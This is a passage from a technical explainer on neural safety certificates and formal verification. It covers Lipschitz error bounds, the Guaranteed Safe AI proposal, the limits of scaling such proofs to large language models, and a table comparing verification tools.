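Steep controllers make this difficult. Suppose the model is exact at the equilibrium, and its error grows by at most 0.01 per unit of state and 0.01 per unit of control input. If the controller has a Lipschitz constant of 84, the limit Wei and colleagues set for their cart-pole, the error can reach

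0.01 + 0.01 × 84 = 0.85

times the distance from the equilibrium. With their robot arm's limit of 3, it is at most 0.04 times the distance. A small error in the motor model can therefore invalidate the cart-pole's certificate, while the arm's might survive.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes seeking proofs of this kind for AI systems in general. The approach has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm. Neural certificates are a small working example, with f as the world model and the unsafe set as the specification.

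An obvious objection is that the networks in the earlier sections are far smaller than large language models. The Darboux barrier function, one of the largest of them, has 66,000 weights and constants and only two inputs. Large language models have billions of parameters and can take thousands of words as input. For a system with 1,000 continuous inputs, a grid with only two cells per axis would have about 10³⁰¹ cells. Murray notes that Lipschitz certification has reached networks with a billion parameters, but such a certificate covers only small changes to one input, not every input the network might receive.

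A common reply is that the proof need not cover the large model, because a barrier function's safety filter can correct the actions of any controller, however large. The computation needed for verification then depends on the filter and the state dimension. The difficulty is now to build an accurate world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the most serious AI risks involve people, biology and other systems for which nobody has sufficiently accurate models or data. Evidence from neural certificates supports this concern, since verifiers work well when a few equations describe the system but already struggle with a drone in 12 dimensions. LLM2Cert suggests that language models will make proofs easier to write, but this would not make the world model more accurate.

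### The methods compared

The table refers to the methods as researchers have used them for certificates. The exponent k is the one in the cell-count law.

| Method | Functions handled | Guarantee | Main cost driver | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | polynomials, ReLU networks | exact | polynomial degree or on-off patterns | timeout after adding a layer or a variable |
| dReal | most formulas on a bounded domain, including tanh and sine | "unsatisfiable" is a proof, usually outside a ball | boxes, k = 1 | timeout, or false counterexamples where margins are small |
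| Mixed-integer solver | ReLU networks with piecewise-affine dynamics | exact up to about 10⁻⁶ | number of unstable neurons | timeout, or a proof about an inaccurate model |
| α,β-CROWN | almost any computation graph | sound in exact arithmetic, usually outside a neighbourhood or up to a tolerance | boxes, k = 2 for smooth functions and k = 1 at creases | "unknown" at the time limit |
| Hyperlyve | ReLU certificates with smooth dynamics | stability outside a radius of 10⁻⁶ | number of regions, and boxes within them | too many regions, or dynamics that are hard to bound |
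| Lipschitz grid | functions with a known Lipschitz constant, including expected values | sound in exact arithmetic; a probability bound for random systems | cells, k = 1 | overestimated Lipschitz constant |
| SMT solvers with Lean | short formulas | exact | search for a proof | no proof within the time limit |
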